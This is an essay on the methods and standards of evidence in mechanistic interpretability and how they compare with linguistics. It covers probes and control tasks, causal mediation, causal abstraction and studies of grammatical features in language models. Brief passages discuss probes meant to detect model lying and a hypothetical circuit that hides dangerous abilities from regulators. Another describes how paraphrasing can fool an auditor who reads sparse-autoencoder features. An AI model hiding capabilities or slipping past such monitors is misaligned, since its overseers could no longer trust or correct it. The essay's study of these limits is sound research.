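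Interpretability researchers have a good answer to the microprocessor objection, which is to test their methods on networks whose workings they already know. Vilas and colleagues recommend this as a form of severe testing, in which a method must be likely to show that a hypothesis is false if it is. Millière and Buckner describe RASP, a programming language that makes such tests practical. A researcher can write a short RASP program and compile it into the weights of a transformer, and a colleague who doesn't know the program can then try to recover it. The method has failed if, for example, the colleague reports a multiplication module where the program has a carrying step.

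A method that passes a test on a compiled network might still fail on a trained one, because compiled networks are probably much tidier. Rebuilding a trained circuit by hand, as Olah's group did, is therefore a useful second check.

### Features, beliefs and workspaces

Even with reliable methods, researchers have to decide what to call the things they find. Williams and colleagues think philosophers can help here, starting with the word "feature". Interpretability researchers use it both for something inside a model, such as a direction in its activations, and for something in the world, such as plurality. Philosophers would call the direction a vehicle and plurality its content. The distinction separates two easily confused questions: which properties a model represents, and whether it represents them with single neurons or whole directions.

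An activation must do more than correlate with a property to represent it. Millière and Buckner give three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories set for representation. The activation must carry information about the property, it must affect the model's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and the model must be able to misrepresent the property.

The third condition is useful for explaining mistakes because it can separate errors that would need different repairs. Suppose a model reads "The key to the cabinets" and predicts "are". If its mark for the subject is plural, the model has misrepresented the subject. If the mark is singular but some other component outweighs it, the model represented the number correctly and went wrong later.

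The stakes are higher for belief because people hope to detect when models lie. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes often relied on patterns that correlated with truth in the training examples but didn't carry over to other statements. They also objected that a belief has to guide what its holder does. Marks and Tegmark then used better examples and shifted activations along the direction their probes had found, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

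This exchange shows that philosophy can be useful, because a point about the meaning of "belief" led to an experiment that could have had a negative result. Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four requirements for belief, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

Williams and colleagues are less convincing on deception. They define it as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, then imagine three circuits that standard methods might label deceptive: one hides dangerous abilities from regulators, one suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and one withholds a diagnosis and sends a user with chest pain to emergency care. They rightly say that developers should treat these differently. But by their definition only the first is clearly deceptive, since a model can decline to give an address without causing a false belief. Applying the definition strictly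 would draw much of the distinction for which they turn to ethics.

Interpretability researchers might also be tempted to borrow global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, many specialised processes work in parallel in the brain, and only a little information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all of them can use it. Its supporters use it to explain why we are conscious of some information and not the rest.

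A transformer's residual stream looks like a workspace because all the attention heads and perceptrons read from it and write to it. Millière and Buckner compare it to addressable memory. But a transformer with random weights has the same structure, so calling the stream a workspace would not explain anything about what a model has learned.

The term would be justified if researchers found the properties that the architecture doesn't guarantee. They might look for a small part of a model's activations that represents "France", and check whether changing it to "Japan" changes the model's answers about the capital, the currency and the language together. They would also need to show that this part has limited capacity, so that a second country tends to displace the first. These results would show that some information is widely available inside the model. They would show that the model is conscious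 only if consciousness is nothing more than wide availability, which philosophers dispute.

### Explaining or relabelling

A cognitive term explains something about a model if it predicts what the model will do in new situations better than a plainer description does. "Language network" meets this standard to some extent in Han and colleagues' work, because the term correctly suggests that lesions will spare reasoning. It meets the standard less well in AlKhamissi and colleagues' work, where "units needed to process text" would have predicted the results just as well.

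Behaviour alone is usually not enough to tell whether a model understands a task. Millière and Buckner discuss a 2023 study in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on classic stories about false beliefs. Another researcher then made small changes to the stories that should have made no difference to anyone who understood them, and the model did much worse.

Lesioning a set of neurons, or disabling them, could help researchers decide whether "theory of mind" is the right name for them. Two simpler descriptions are that the neurons track any out-of-date information or that they process any text about people. Suppose Anna photographs her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves the keys to a cabinet. Researchers ask a model three questions about this story, then ask them again with the neurons disabled.

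| Question | If the neurons represent beliefs | If they track outdated information | If they process text about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will Anna look for her keys? | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Where are the keys in the photograph? | No change | Worse | Worse |
| Where are the keys now? | No change | No change | Worse |

All three descriptions predict that the model will do worse on the question about Anna. A researcher who asked only that question could call the neurons a theory of mind network without ruling out the other two descriptions.

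## What counts as evidence in each field

These fields all try to rule out rival explanations, but in different ways. A linguist may reject a rule because of one sentence, while a psycholinguist wants to see the same result in dozens of people. Interpretability researchers can repeat an experiment exactly, but they often do so on only one or two networks.

### Judgements, reading times, scores and lesions

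Theoretical linguists rely mostly on acceptability judgements. They ask speakers, often starting with themselves, which of two similar sentences sounds right. A few speakers are enough for "The keys to the cabinet are/*is", because nearly everyone agrees. Subtler contrasts need more speakers, and linguists have to check that people aren't rejecting a sentence just because it is long or describes something odd. A single clear judgement can refute a general rule, as the judgement about "keys" refutes the rule that a verb agrees with the nearest noun.

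Linguists also compare languages, since a pattern that recurs in many of them is unlikely to be an accident of English. A pattern shared by related languages is weaker evidence, because they may have inherited it from the same source. Spanish and Italian inherited much of their grammar from Latin, so a pattern they share may count as only one observation.

Psycholinguists look for small effects in noisy data, so they need controlled stimuli and statistics. To find out whether readers slow down at "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", they write many such sentences, match the two versions of each for length and word frequency, and show each reader only one version. They want the result to hold for other people and other sentences. If the effect varies between people with standard deviation σ_P and between sentences with standard deviation σ_S, and single measurements have noise σ_E, the standard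 error of the average effect is

SE = √(σ_P²/P + σ_S²/S + σ_E²/(P × S)),

where P is the number of people and S the number of sentences. Suppose the three standard deviations are 40, 40 and 200 milliseconds. With 40 people and 10 sentences, the standard error is 17 milliseconds. Ten times as many people would reduce it to 13, while ten times as many sentences would reduce it to 8. Even a million people couldn't bring it below 12.6, because there would still be only ten sentences.

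An interpretability study that tests thousands of sentences on one model has the opposite problem. The model takes the place of the person, so P is 1, and researchers can't learn how much models differ by testing more sentences on it.

Computational linguists report scores on benchmarks, and a score means little without a baseline. If the subject and the noun nearest the verb are both singular or both plural in 95 of 100 test sentences, a model that always makes the verb agree with the nearest noun scores 95%. Researchers can compare their model with that rule, or test it only on sentences where the rule fails.

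Neuroscientists who study brain damage look for dissociations, such as a patient who can no longer choose between "are" and "is" but can still add. Grammar and arithmetic may depend on different parts of the brain, or the grammar test may be harder. If grammar needs 80% of some general resource, such as attention, and arithmetic needs 50%, damage that leaves 60% will impair grammar but not arithmetic. No amount of damage to that resource alone could do the reverse, so a second patient who can choose the verb but can't add makes the shared-resource explanation much less likely. Neuroscientists call the two cases together a double dissociation. Han and colleagues found this pattern in language models, where the neurons for language and those for formal reasoning each mattered mainly in their own domain. A double dissociation still doesn't show what either part computes, as the microprocessor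 study illustrates.

Interpretability researchers treat causal interventions as their strongest evidence and often summarise the results in a faithfulness score, like the one in the BlackboxNLP contest. They also train probes, although a high probe score is easier to get and harder to interpret.

### Has the probe just learned the task?

A probe that labels nouns and verbs correctly may be reading grammatical information from a model's activations. Or it may only be recognising each word and remembering that "cabinet" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising:

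1. Take a real task, such as assigning one of 45 parts of speech to every word in a collection of English text.
2. Build a control task by giving each distinct word a random part of speech and keeping it fixed. "Cabinet" might become an adverb everywhere it occurs.
3. Train the same kind of probe on both tasks, using the same activations.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first. The result is the probe's selectivity.

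A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising the random label of each word. Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

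The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn nearly any random labelling. Its 0.1-point advantage over the linear probe is therefore no reason to think it has found more grammatical information.

Measuring selectivity can change which layer appears to represent parts of speech better. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe that memorises.

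Others have criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that it doesn't resemble language. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. A probe can score well on a control task because the random labels are assigned by word, and activations carry information about which word it is.

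*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to measure how few bits someone would need to send the labels to a person who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule requires more bits, even if it ends up equally accurate. Barez and colleagues take low selectivity to mean that researchers can't tell what the probe exploited, which seems right because the property might still be in the activations.

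Researchers can also design a control to test a specific alternative explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so the probes might only have learned to recognise early positions. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, so they had learned something besides position.

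None of these measures shows that the model uses what the probe reads, which takes an intervention.

### How much of an effect passes through one component

Causal mediation analysis separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator, from the rest. For example, a drug may prevent heart attacks partly by lowering blood pressure, the mediator, and partly in other ways. In a language model, the input is the cause, the choice of verb is the outcome, and the mediator can be a neuron, an attention head or a direction in the activations. Mueller and colleagues sort interpretability research by type of mediator because studies often don't say what their basic causal units are.

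Let x be "The keys to the cabinet" and x′ "The key to the cabinets". Let M(x) be the output of some attention head when the model reads x, and let D(x, m) be the model's preference for "are" over "is" when it reads x but the head's output is m. Then:

- total effect = D(x′, M(x′)) − D(x, M(x))
- indirect effect = D(x, M(x′)) − D(x, M(x))
- direct effect = D(x′, M(x)) − D(x, M(x))

Activation patching measures the indirect effect. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the total effect was −4.16 and the indirect effect was −2.77. To find the direct effect, a researcher would do the opposite swap, running the model on "The key to the cabinets" with the head's output from "The keys to the cabinet". If D were 0.69, the direct effect would be 0.69 − 2.08 = −1.39, and the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total.

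The effect of patching two components together isn't always the sum of their separate effects. Suppose two heads both carry the subject's number, and the model predicts "are" if either signals a plural. Patching one head changes nothing, so each has an indirect effect of zero, but patching both reverses the choice. A researcher who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and describes it as the main weakness of causal methods. A lesion can mislead a neuroscientist in the same way if another part of the brain can take over.

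### Does the component play the right role?

Mediation measures how much a component matters, while causal abstraction, the approach Millière proposes, uses matching swaps in a network and an algorithm to test whether the component plays the role of a particular variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call these swaps interchange interventions and note that they are the same operation as activation patching. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network does what the algorithm predicts:

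IIA = (swaps with matching outputs) / (all swaps).

Suppose the algorithm has one variable, the number of the subject, and researchers think they know which part of the activations carries it. They try six swaps, with these invented results:

| Phrase the model reads | Phrase that supplies the swapped part | Algorithm predicts | Network predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | The key to the cabinet | is | is |
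| The keys to the cabinet | The key to the cabinets | is | **are** |
| The keys to the cabinet | The keys to the cabinets | are | are |
| The key to the cabinets | The keys to the cabinets | are | are |
| The key to the cabinets | The keys to the cabinet | are | are |
| The key to the cabinets | The key to the cabinet | is | is |

Five of the six match, so the IIA is 83%. But in the third and sixth rows the two subjects have the same number, so the algorithm predicts no change. A part of the network that did nothing would match in both rows and score 33%. On the four informative swaps, the accuracy is 75%. An IIA is hard to judge without knowing which swaps researchers chose.

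Researchers also have to find the right part of the activations to change. Suppose two neurons both mix the number of the subject (s) with the number of the nearest noun (n), where plural is +1 and singular is −1. The first neuron's activation is s + n and the second's is s − n, so "The keys to the cabinet" gives (0, 2) and "The key to the cabinets" gives (0, −2). Swapping the first neuron's activation between the two sentences changes nothing, and swapping the second's changes the number of both nouns. But half the sum of the two activations is s. If a researcher starts with "The keys to the cabinet" and changes the sum from 2 to −2 while keeping the difference fixed, the result is (−2, 0), which matches "The key to the cabinet".

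Distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically, by learning a rotation to apply to the activations before each swap. Geiger's group used it on a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, that is, whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The group found no set of individual neurons that corresponded to the steps of the obvious algorithm, but it did find the steps after rotating the activations.

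A method that learns where to intervene needs a control, just as a probe does. CausalGym (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) is a benchmark that compares causal interpretability methods on linguistic tasks. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), CausalGym applied Hewitt and Liang's idea of control tasks to causal abstraction, and was one of the studies in which such methods scored above chance on networks with random weights. For agreement, a control might look for a swap that makes the model output "apple" after plural subjects and "seven" after singular ones. No model has learned that rule, so a method that appears to find it must have introduced the rule itself.

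### A map that can fit anything

A rotation is a fairly restricted way to rearrange activations, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map between network and algorithm can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the network keeps different inputs distinct in every layer and that changing the activations of any one layer can produce any output.

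A map with this much freedom can identify the two phrases from their activations, calculate which verb the algorithm would choose after the swap, and pick an activation that makes the network produce that verb. The network itself doesn't need to contain anything like the algorithm's variables.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one person gives something to another, like the earlier one about Mary and John, and an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. Their largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, when its weights were random. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

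Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They say the network does implement all those algorithms in a minimal sense, because a researcher can use the map to control the network in each algorithm's terms. But they argue that not every claim that the network implements an algorithm is a good explanation.

Their example uses the task with two pairs of objects. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the answers. A different circuit stores whether the first pair matches and works out the final answer directly from all four objects. It has no component for the second pair, but whether that pair matches follows from what the circuit does store. If the first pair matches and the final answer is "same relation", the second pair must match too. Under a sufficiently permissive map, this circuit therefore also counts as following the obvious algorithm, though many people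 would feel that it doesn't.

Geiger and colleagues explain that feeling by noting that we usually want an explanation to cover more than one fixed set of inputs. Suppose a child has learned to compare the relations between shapes and faces. If the explanation is that she follows the obvious algorithm, she should also be able to do it with arrows that point up or down. An explanation that relies on an artificial map gives no reason to expect this. They cite work in which researchers located a model's variables with linear maps and could then predict how it would do on unusual versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

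The experiments support this reply. When Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names, their accuracy was low. But the maps had passed the test on new sentences with familiar names, so a held-out test is useful only if its inputs differ enough from the training inputs. Tests of agreement should at least use new nouns and new sentence structures.

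Limiting the maps to linear ones is a simpler protection, but it assumes that models store variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable in another way, though a small recurrent network trained to repeat sequences does. This is modest evidence for the assumption, since most researchers have looked with linear methods. Linear maps aren't completely safe either, because they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Salhan and Voudouris would instead restrict the maps with phonological rules (*Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

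### Many explanations for one small network

Even strict criteria can leave too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A model could use this function to check whether "keys" and "cabinet" differ in grammatical number.

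A network can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", among other ways. Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave the right answers without the rest of the network. They could interpret each circuit in 536 ways on average. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 places in the network that matched one or the other with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

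The same neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when its inputs a and b are both 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "a or b" if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and "a and b" if we count only activations above 1.5.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

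The disagreement is somewhat smaller than these totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference that matters less to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. But different algorithms for the same network also met their criteria, and choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

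Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that give the same predictions from different starting points. The networks are also tiny, and large language models may behave differently, though Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. The first reply is a good one for engineers, but it's less useful to a linguist who hopes to learn which algorithm a model uses, because the evidence doesn't determine that.

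*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same point to realists. They can believe that each network has one true algorithm, but they still need evidence that singles it out. Interchange interventions usually distinguish between explanations better than ablation does, because they test more specific predictions. Removing tests can never reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. If several fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them, not just the one that a method happened to return.

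### The dead salmon

The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Standard analyses found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. A scan covers thousands of places, so some will pass an uncorrected test by chance, just as some wrong rules for the Turkish plural would. Researchers usually deal with this by setting a stricter threshold when they run many tests.

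The interpretability version uses a network with random weights. The paper's example is such a version of BERT, whose activations still correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative. A correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations. Other cases are harder because a random network still turns different words into different activations. A probe can learn to recognise "wonderful" and "awful" from these activations and do much better than chance, although the network has learned nothing. Other researchers have found that sparse autoencoders also produce plausible features from random networks.

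The paper therefore recommends comparing each result with the results of the same method on randomised networks. A researcher could measure a probe's accuracy on the trained model and on 20 copies with random weights. If accuracy is higher on the trained model than on all 20 copies, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The baseline has to suit the claim. If a researcher claims that a model acquired a mechanism late in training, a checkpoint from halfway through is a better baseline than random weights. If the claim is about one layer, randomising only that layer makes sense.

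Better statistics can show how much a result varies and whether a random network would give the same one. But they don't help researchers choose between two explanations that fit equally well, and they don't help if researchers measure the wrong thing, for example by reporting a probe's accuracy as evidence that a model *uses* some property.

### Explanations that change with a synonym

Researchers often read features from a replacement, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder (which imitates one multilayer perceptron), so many interpretability claims are only indirectly about the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) asked how closely these replacements follow the original when the wording of a sentence changes. They worry about a safety auditor who reads features from a request that involves growing a culture. In one wording, the strongest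 features concern pathogens. After a small change, they concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

To measure such changes, they took the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase and calculated the Jaccard index:

J = (features in both sets) / (features in either set).

Two sets of 20 features that share ten have a Jaccard index of 10/30, or 0.33. In GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the index to 0.27 in the worst layer, or eight to nine shared features. When another language model rewrote the sentence, the index fell to 0.05, or about two shared features. Most other combinations of model and replacement were more stable.

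These tests can find bad cases but can't rule out worse ones. Ladner and Althoff therefore used formal verification, which proves a bound for a whole region of activations. They call a replacement δ-equivalent to the original if no number in its output differs by more than δ anywhere in the region. They searched for bad cases to get a lower bound on the smallest possible δ, and used a verifier to prove an upper bound. Both bounds rose in GPT-2's later layers, so the growing difference between replacement and original isn't just a result of cautious proofs. When they retrained one sparse autoencoder with this test in mind, the proven upper bound fell by about 90%.

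Even then, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive a paraphrase. They think the model may be partly responsible, since GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction after 21% of the single-word substitutions. If the model processes the two sentences differently, a faithful replacement should show different features. Substituting a dictionary synonym can also change a sentence's meaning. The bound on δ is better evidence about faithfulness than the Jaccard index, because it compares the replacement with the model on the same input. But it covers one layer at a time and is far from a guarantee about a whole model.

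Linguists who write minimal pairs decide beforehand whether the difference between the sentences should matter, which is a useful habit. For example, an explanation of agreement should be the same for "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cupboard", but should differ for "The key to the cabinet".

### From one model to others

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what we learn about other models when we find a circuit in one. Cognitive scientists have struggled with a similar question, because many of their participants have been English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. They at least know they want to generalise to people, but it is less clear what population a study of GPT-2 is supposed to represent.

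It's also unclear what it means for two models to have the same circuit. The third head in one model's layer 5 has no special relationship with the third head in another's, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott lists five ways in which mechanisms could correspond. For agreement, they might look like this:

| Kind of correspondence | Possible claim about two models |
|---|---|
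| Functional | Both have a head that carries the subject's number to the verb |
| Developmental | The head appears after a similar amount of training |
| Positional | It is at a similar depth in both |
| Relational | It passes information to the same kinds of components |
| Configurational | Its weights have a similar geometric arrangement |

Trott tested two of these with a simple kind of head, which attends to the token just before the current one. He used nine versions of each of four Pythia models, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and measured the share of each head's attention that went to the previous token. These heads developed very similarly in all four sizes. They appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation in the strength of the strongest head. In larger models they appeared somewhat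 earlier and became stronger. Their position in the model varied much more than their development did.

This is good evidence that a claim can generalise in one respect but not in another. Yao and colleagues saw something similar within one model, where the main attention head for agreement changed during training.

But Trott chose an easy case. Nearly every language model needs information about the previous word, and his models shared their training data and basic design, so they are more like related languages, such as Spanish and Italian, than unrelated ones. He also measured only where the heads attend, which he says isn't enough to establish what they do. A study of agreement in models with different designs, trained on different text, would be a harder test.

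### Where the standards agree and where they conflict

Researchers in all these fields accept that a good explanation should do better than an appropriate alternative and correctly predict new cases. To test an explanation against an alternative, a linguist looks for a sentence that two rules treat differently, a psycholinguist matches two sentences for length, and an interpretability researcher trains a control probe or randomises a network.

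Linguists and interpretability researchers disagree most about exceptions. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90% is a good score in interpretability, but linguists would doubt a grammatical rule that gave the wrong verb in one sentence out of ten. Linguists can attribute some exceptions to performance rather than competence, and interpretability researchers can attribute them to competing components, but either explanation needs its own evidence. For a model, that evidence could be that removing the interfering component restores the right verb.

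The other serious conflict is over whether an explanation must be unique. More data won't settle it, because linguists and psycholinguists usually want to know which theory is true, while pragmatic interpretability researchers want one that works. They could still agree on the facts if researchers reported every explanation that passed their tests.

A dispute about whether a model uses the subject's number or some more complicated rule is easier to settle. Before looking inside the model, each side would write down its algorithm, the kinds of map it allows between the algorithm and the model, and the score that would count as failure. Both sides would get the same amount of data to find their variables in the model. They would then test those variables on new nouns, longer phrases and another language, with control tasks and randomised networks as baselines, and repeat the procedure on several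 independently trained models. If one algorithm predicted the results of the interventions well and the other didn't, most people in any of these fields would accept the result. If both did well, the two sides would look for a swap for which the algorithms predict different verbs.

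## Whether mechanisms inside models match the categories of grammar

A mechanism can match a category of grammar, such as "plural subject", more or less closely. The match is weakest if researchers can only decode the category, meaning that a probe can predict from a model's activations whether the subject is plural. The match is closer if the model uses the category, so that changing the activations that carry it changes the verb. The match is closest if the model implements the linguist's rule, working out the number of the subject in any kind of sentence and making the verb agree.

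The more closely a model's mechanisms match the categories of grammar, the more linguistics can help explain the model. If the model follows the rule for subject-verb agreement, a linguist's description of the rule already outlines the model's algorithm. If the model uses the category of subject in some narrower way, linguists can name some parts of the algorithm but can't say how they work together. If researchers can only decode the category from the model's activations, a complete explanation of how the model chooses the verb's form might never mention subjects.

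### What 337 studies report

Graichen and colleagues conclude from their review that transformers have learned a good deal of syntax. They looked for studies published up to July 2025, found 636 candidates and kept 337. Their main percentages are easy to misread because they refer to different groups of studies:

| Finding | Share of what | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 79% report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge | The 140 mechanistic studies | 111 |
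| 85% recover syntactic information with a probe | 147 studies that used probes, including some of the 140 | 125 |
| 81% are purely observational | Probably all 337 articles | 273 |
| 69% study only English | All 337 articles | 233 |

Graichen and colleagues don't say explicitly what the 81% is a share of, but the context suggests all the articles. If so, about 64 studies intervened on a model. Nearly all of these should be among the 140 mechanistic studies, because the review defines "mechanistic" broadly. So perhaps 45% of mechanistic studies intervened, much higher than 19%.

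The 79% figure is based on researchers' own descriptions of their results, and it includes observational studies. A study could count as clear evidence even if it only found that some attention heads correlate with grammatical relations, which would not show that the model uses them.

Publication bias could also inflate the figure, because studies with disappointing results are less likely to appear. Graichen and colleagues mention this possibility but don't estimate its size. About 29 of the 140 mechanistic studies did not report clear evidence. If such studies were half as likely to appear as positive ones, researchers carried out about 58 of them, and the share of positive results falls from 79% to roughly 66%. If they were a quarter as likely to appear, it falls to roughly 49%. The review includes preprints, which should reduce the bias, but it can't include results that nobody wrote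 up.

Many of the studies also examine the same model, BERT, which accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants included. Fifty studies that found grammatical subjects in BERT would be good evidence about BERT but much weaker evidence about other models.

The number of studies can't show how closely a mechanism matches grammar, so the details of individual experiments matter more. The review includes two of the five experiments below, the one on English and Spanish and the one on features in 23 languages.

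### One kind of gap in seven constructions

In the earlier example "What did Anna buy?", "what" is the filler and the empty place after "buy" is the gap. English has many constructions with a filler and a gap, and most linguistic theories hold that they share some structure, though each also has its own peculiarities. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether language models treat seven of them alike. They paired each one with a similar sentence that has no gap:

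| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked **.** | I know that the man liked **him** |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked **.** | I wonder if the man liked **him** |
| Direct question | Who did the man like **?** | Did the man like **him** |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked **was** | The boy and the man liked **him** |
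| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked **.** | It was clear that the man liked **the boy** |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked **was** | That the man liked **it** |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked **.** | Actually, the man liked **the boy** |

The model has to predict what comes after "liked". After "I know who the man liked", the sentence can end, because "who" is already the object of "liked". After "I know that the man liked", the object is still missing, so "him" is a good continuation and a full stop is not.

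Boguraev and colleagues worked with Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which gave similar results. They used a simple version of distributed alignment search that looks for a single direction **a** in the activations. Let **b** be the activations at some position in the sentence without a gap, and **s** those at the same position in the sentence with a gap. The intervention replaces **b** with

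**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**) **a**.

This gives **b** the value that **s** has along the direction **a** and leaves the rest of **b** unchanged. For example, with only two numbers per activation, let **a** = (0.6, 0.8), **b** = (1, 0) and **s** = (2, 3). The values along **a** are 0.6 for **b** and 3.6 for **s**. The difference is 3, so the intervention adds 3 × **a**, or (1.8, 2.4), to **b**, which gives (2.8, 2.4). Training adjusts **a**, but not the model, until the intervention makes the model predict a full stop instead of "him".

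In the important test, Boguraev and colleagues learned a direction from six constructions and applied it to a seventh that was left out of training. If all seven share a mechanism, a direction learned without any clefts should still make the model end the sentence "It was clear that the man liked" right after the verb.

The directions carried over to the new construction. In sentences with one clause, their effect on it was significantly larger than on two controls at every position, including "the". Since "the" is the same in both sentences, the model must already have passed on the information that a filler came earlier.

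One control was subject–verb agreement, which can also span a long distance but involves no filler. The other used pairs of verbs such as "ran" and "liked", where the model should predict a full stop after "ran" and "him" after "liked", to test whether the direction simply makes a full stop more likely. This second control is informative mainly at the verb, because the words before the verb don't differ in any way that affects the answer.

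So the models use something like a filler–gap dependency across constructions that look quite different, but its details don't match the textbook category. Even within one construction, the effect was weaker when one sentence was about a person and the other about a thing, and linguists don't usually think the structure depends on this. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a later study of how models learn these dependencies, describes a shared representation, but one to which constructions contribute unequally. Directions learned from common constructions tended to work well in other constructions, and rare constructions such as pseudo-clefts tended to respond to directions learned from other constructions.

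Relative clauses were one exception. They are the most common of the seven constructions, but directions learned from them did not transfer widely. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to how little relative clauses resemble the rarer constructions. That may be right, but with only seven constructions, one could find a plausible explanation for almost any pattern.

The biggest departure from the linguist's rule came with longer sentences, where a filler can be several clauses away from its gap, as in "I know who the woman said that the man liked". Boguraev and colleagues applied directions from one-clause sentences to sentences like this. The directions worked up to "woman", as expected, because the two kinds of sentence begin in the same way. They then lost much of their effect at "said" and recovered towards "liked". If the model kept track of an unplaced filler in the same way throughout,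 this drop should not have occurred.

Boguraev and colleagues point out that people's grammatical categories may be fuzzy too. Imperfect transfer could mean that the model has learned a strict human rule badly or a fuzzy one well, and their experiment can't distinguish the two. The experiment also used only English sentences that were built from templates and had a direct object as the filler.

### Grammatical features in 23 languages

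Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features that represent number, gender, tense and similar categories in several languages at once. They compared Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, with Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages:

1. For each language and category, they trained a probe on activations from a middle layer, added up over all the tokens of a sentence. One probe might learn to tell whether a French sentence contains a plural.
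2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's activations from the same layer.
3. They used attribution patching to find the 32 features with the most influence on each probe.
4. They compared these lists of features across languages.

The overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, reached 50% for some categories, so two lists of 32 features shared about 21. One feature was among the most influential for all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Llama's features overlapped about as much as Aya's, so a model doesn't seem to need a balanced mix of languages to develop shared categories.

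When Brinkmann and colleagues removed all the shared features from Llama's activations, the probes' average accuracy fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%. These results show that the probes depend on a small set of shared features. But the researchers added the probes, so this experiment alone doesn't show that Llama itself depends on those features.

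They got better evidence that the model uses these features by forcing one at a time to an unusual value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Raising a feature for the past tense, for example, should turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense translation. This often worked and rarely changed other categories, although for some categories one feature wasn't enough. They usually had to push the feature beyond its normal range, which sometimes made the model write nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe's prediction of a category had little effect on what the model wrote.

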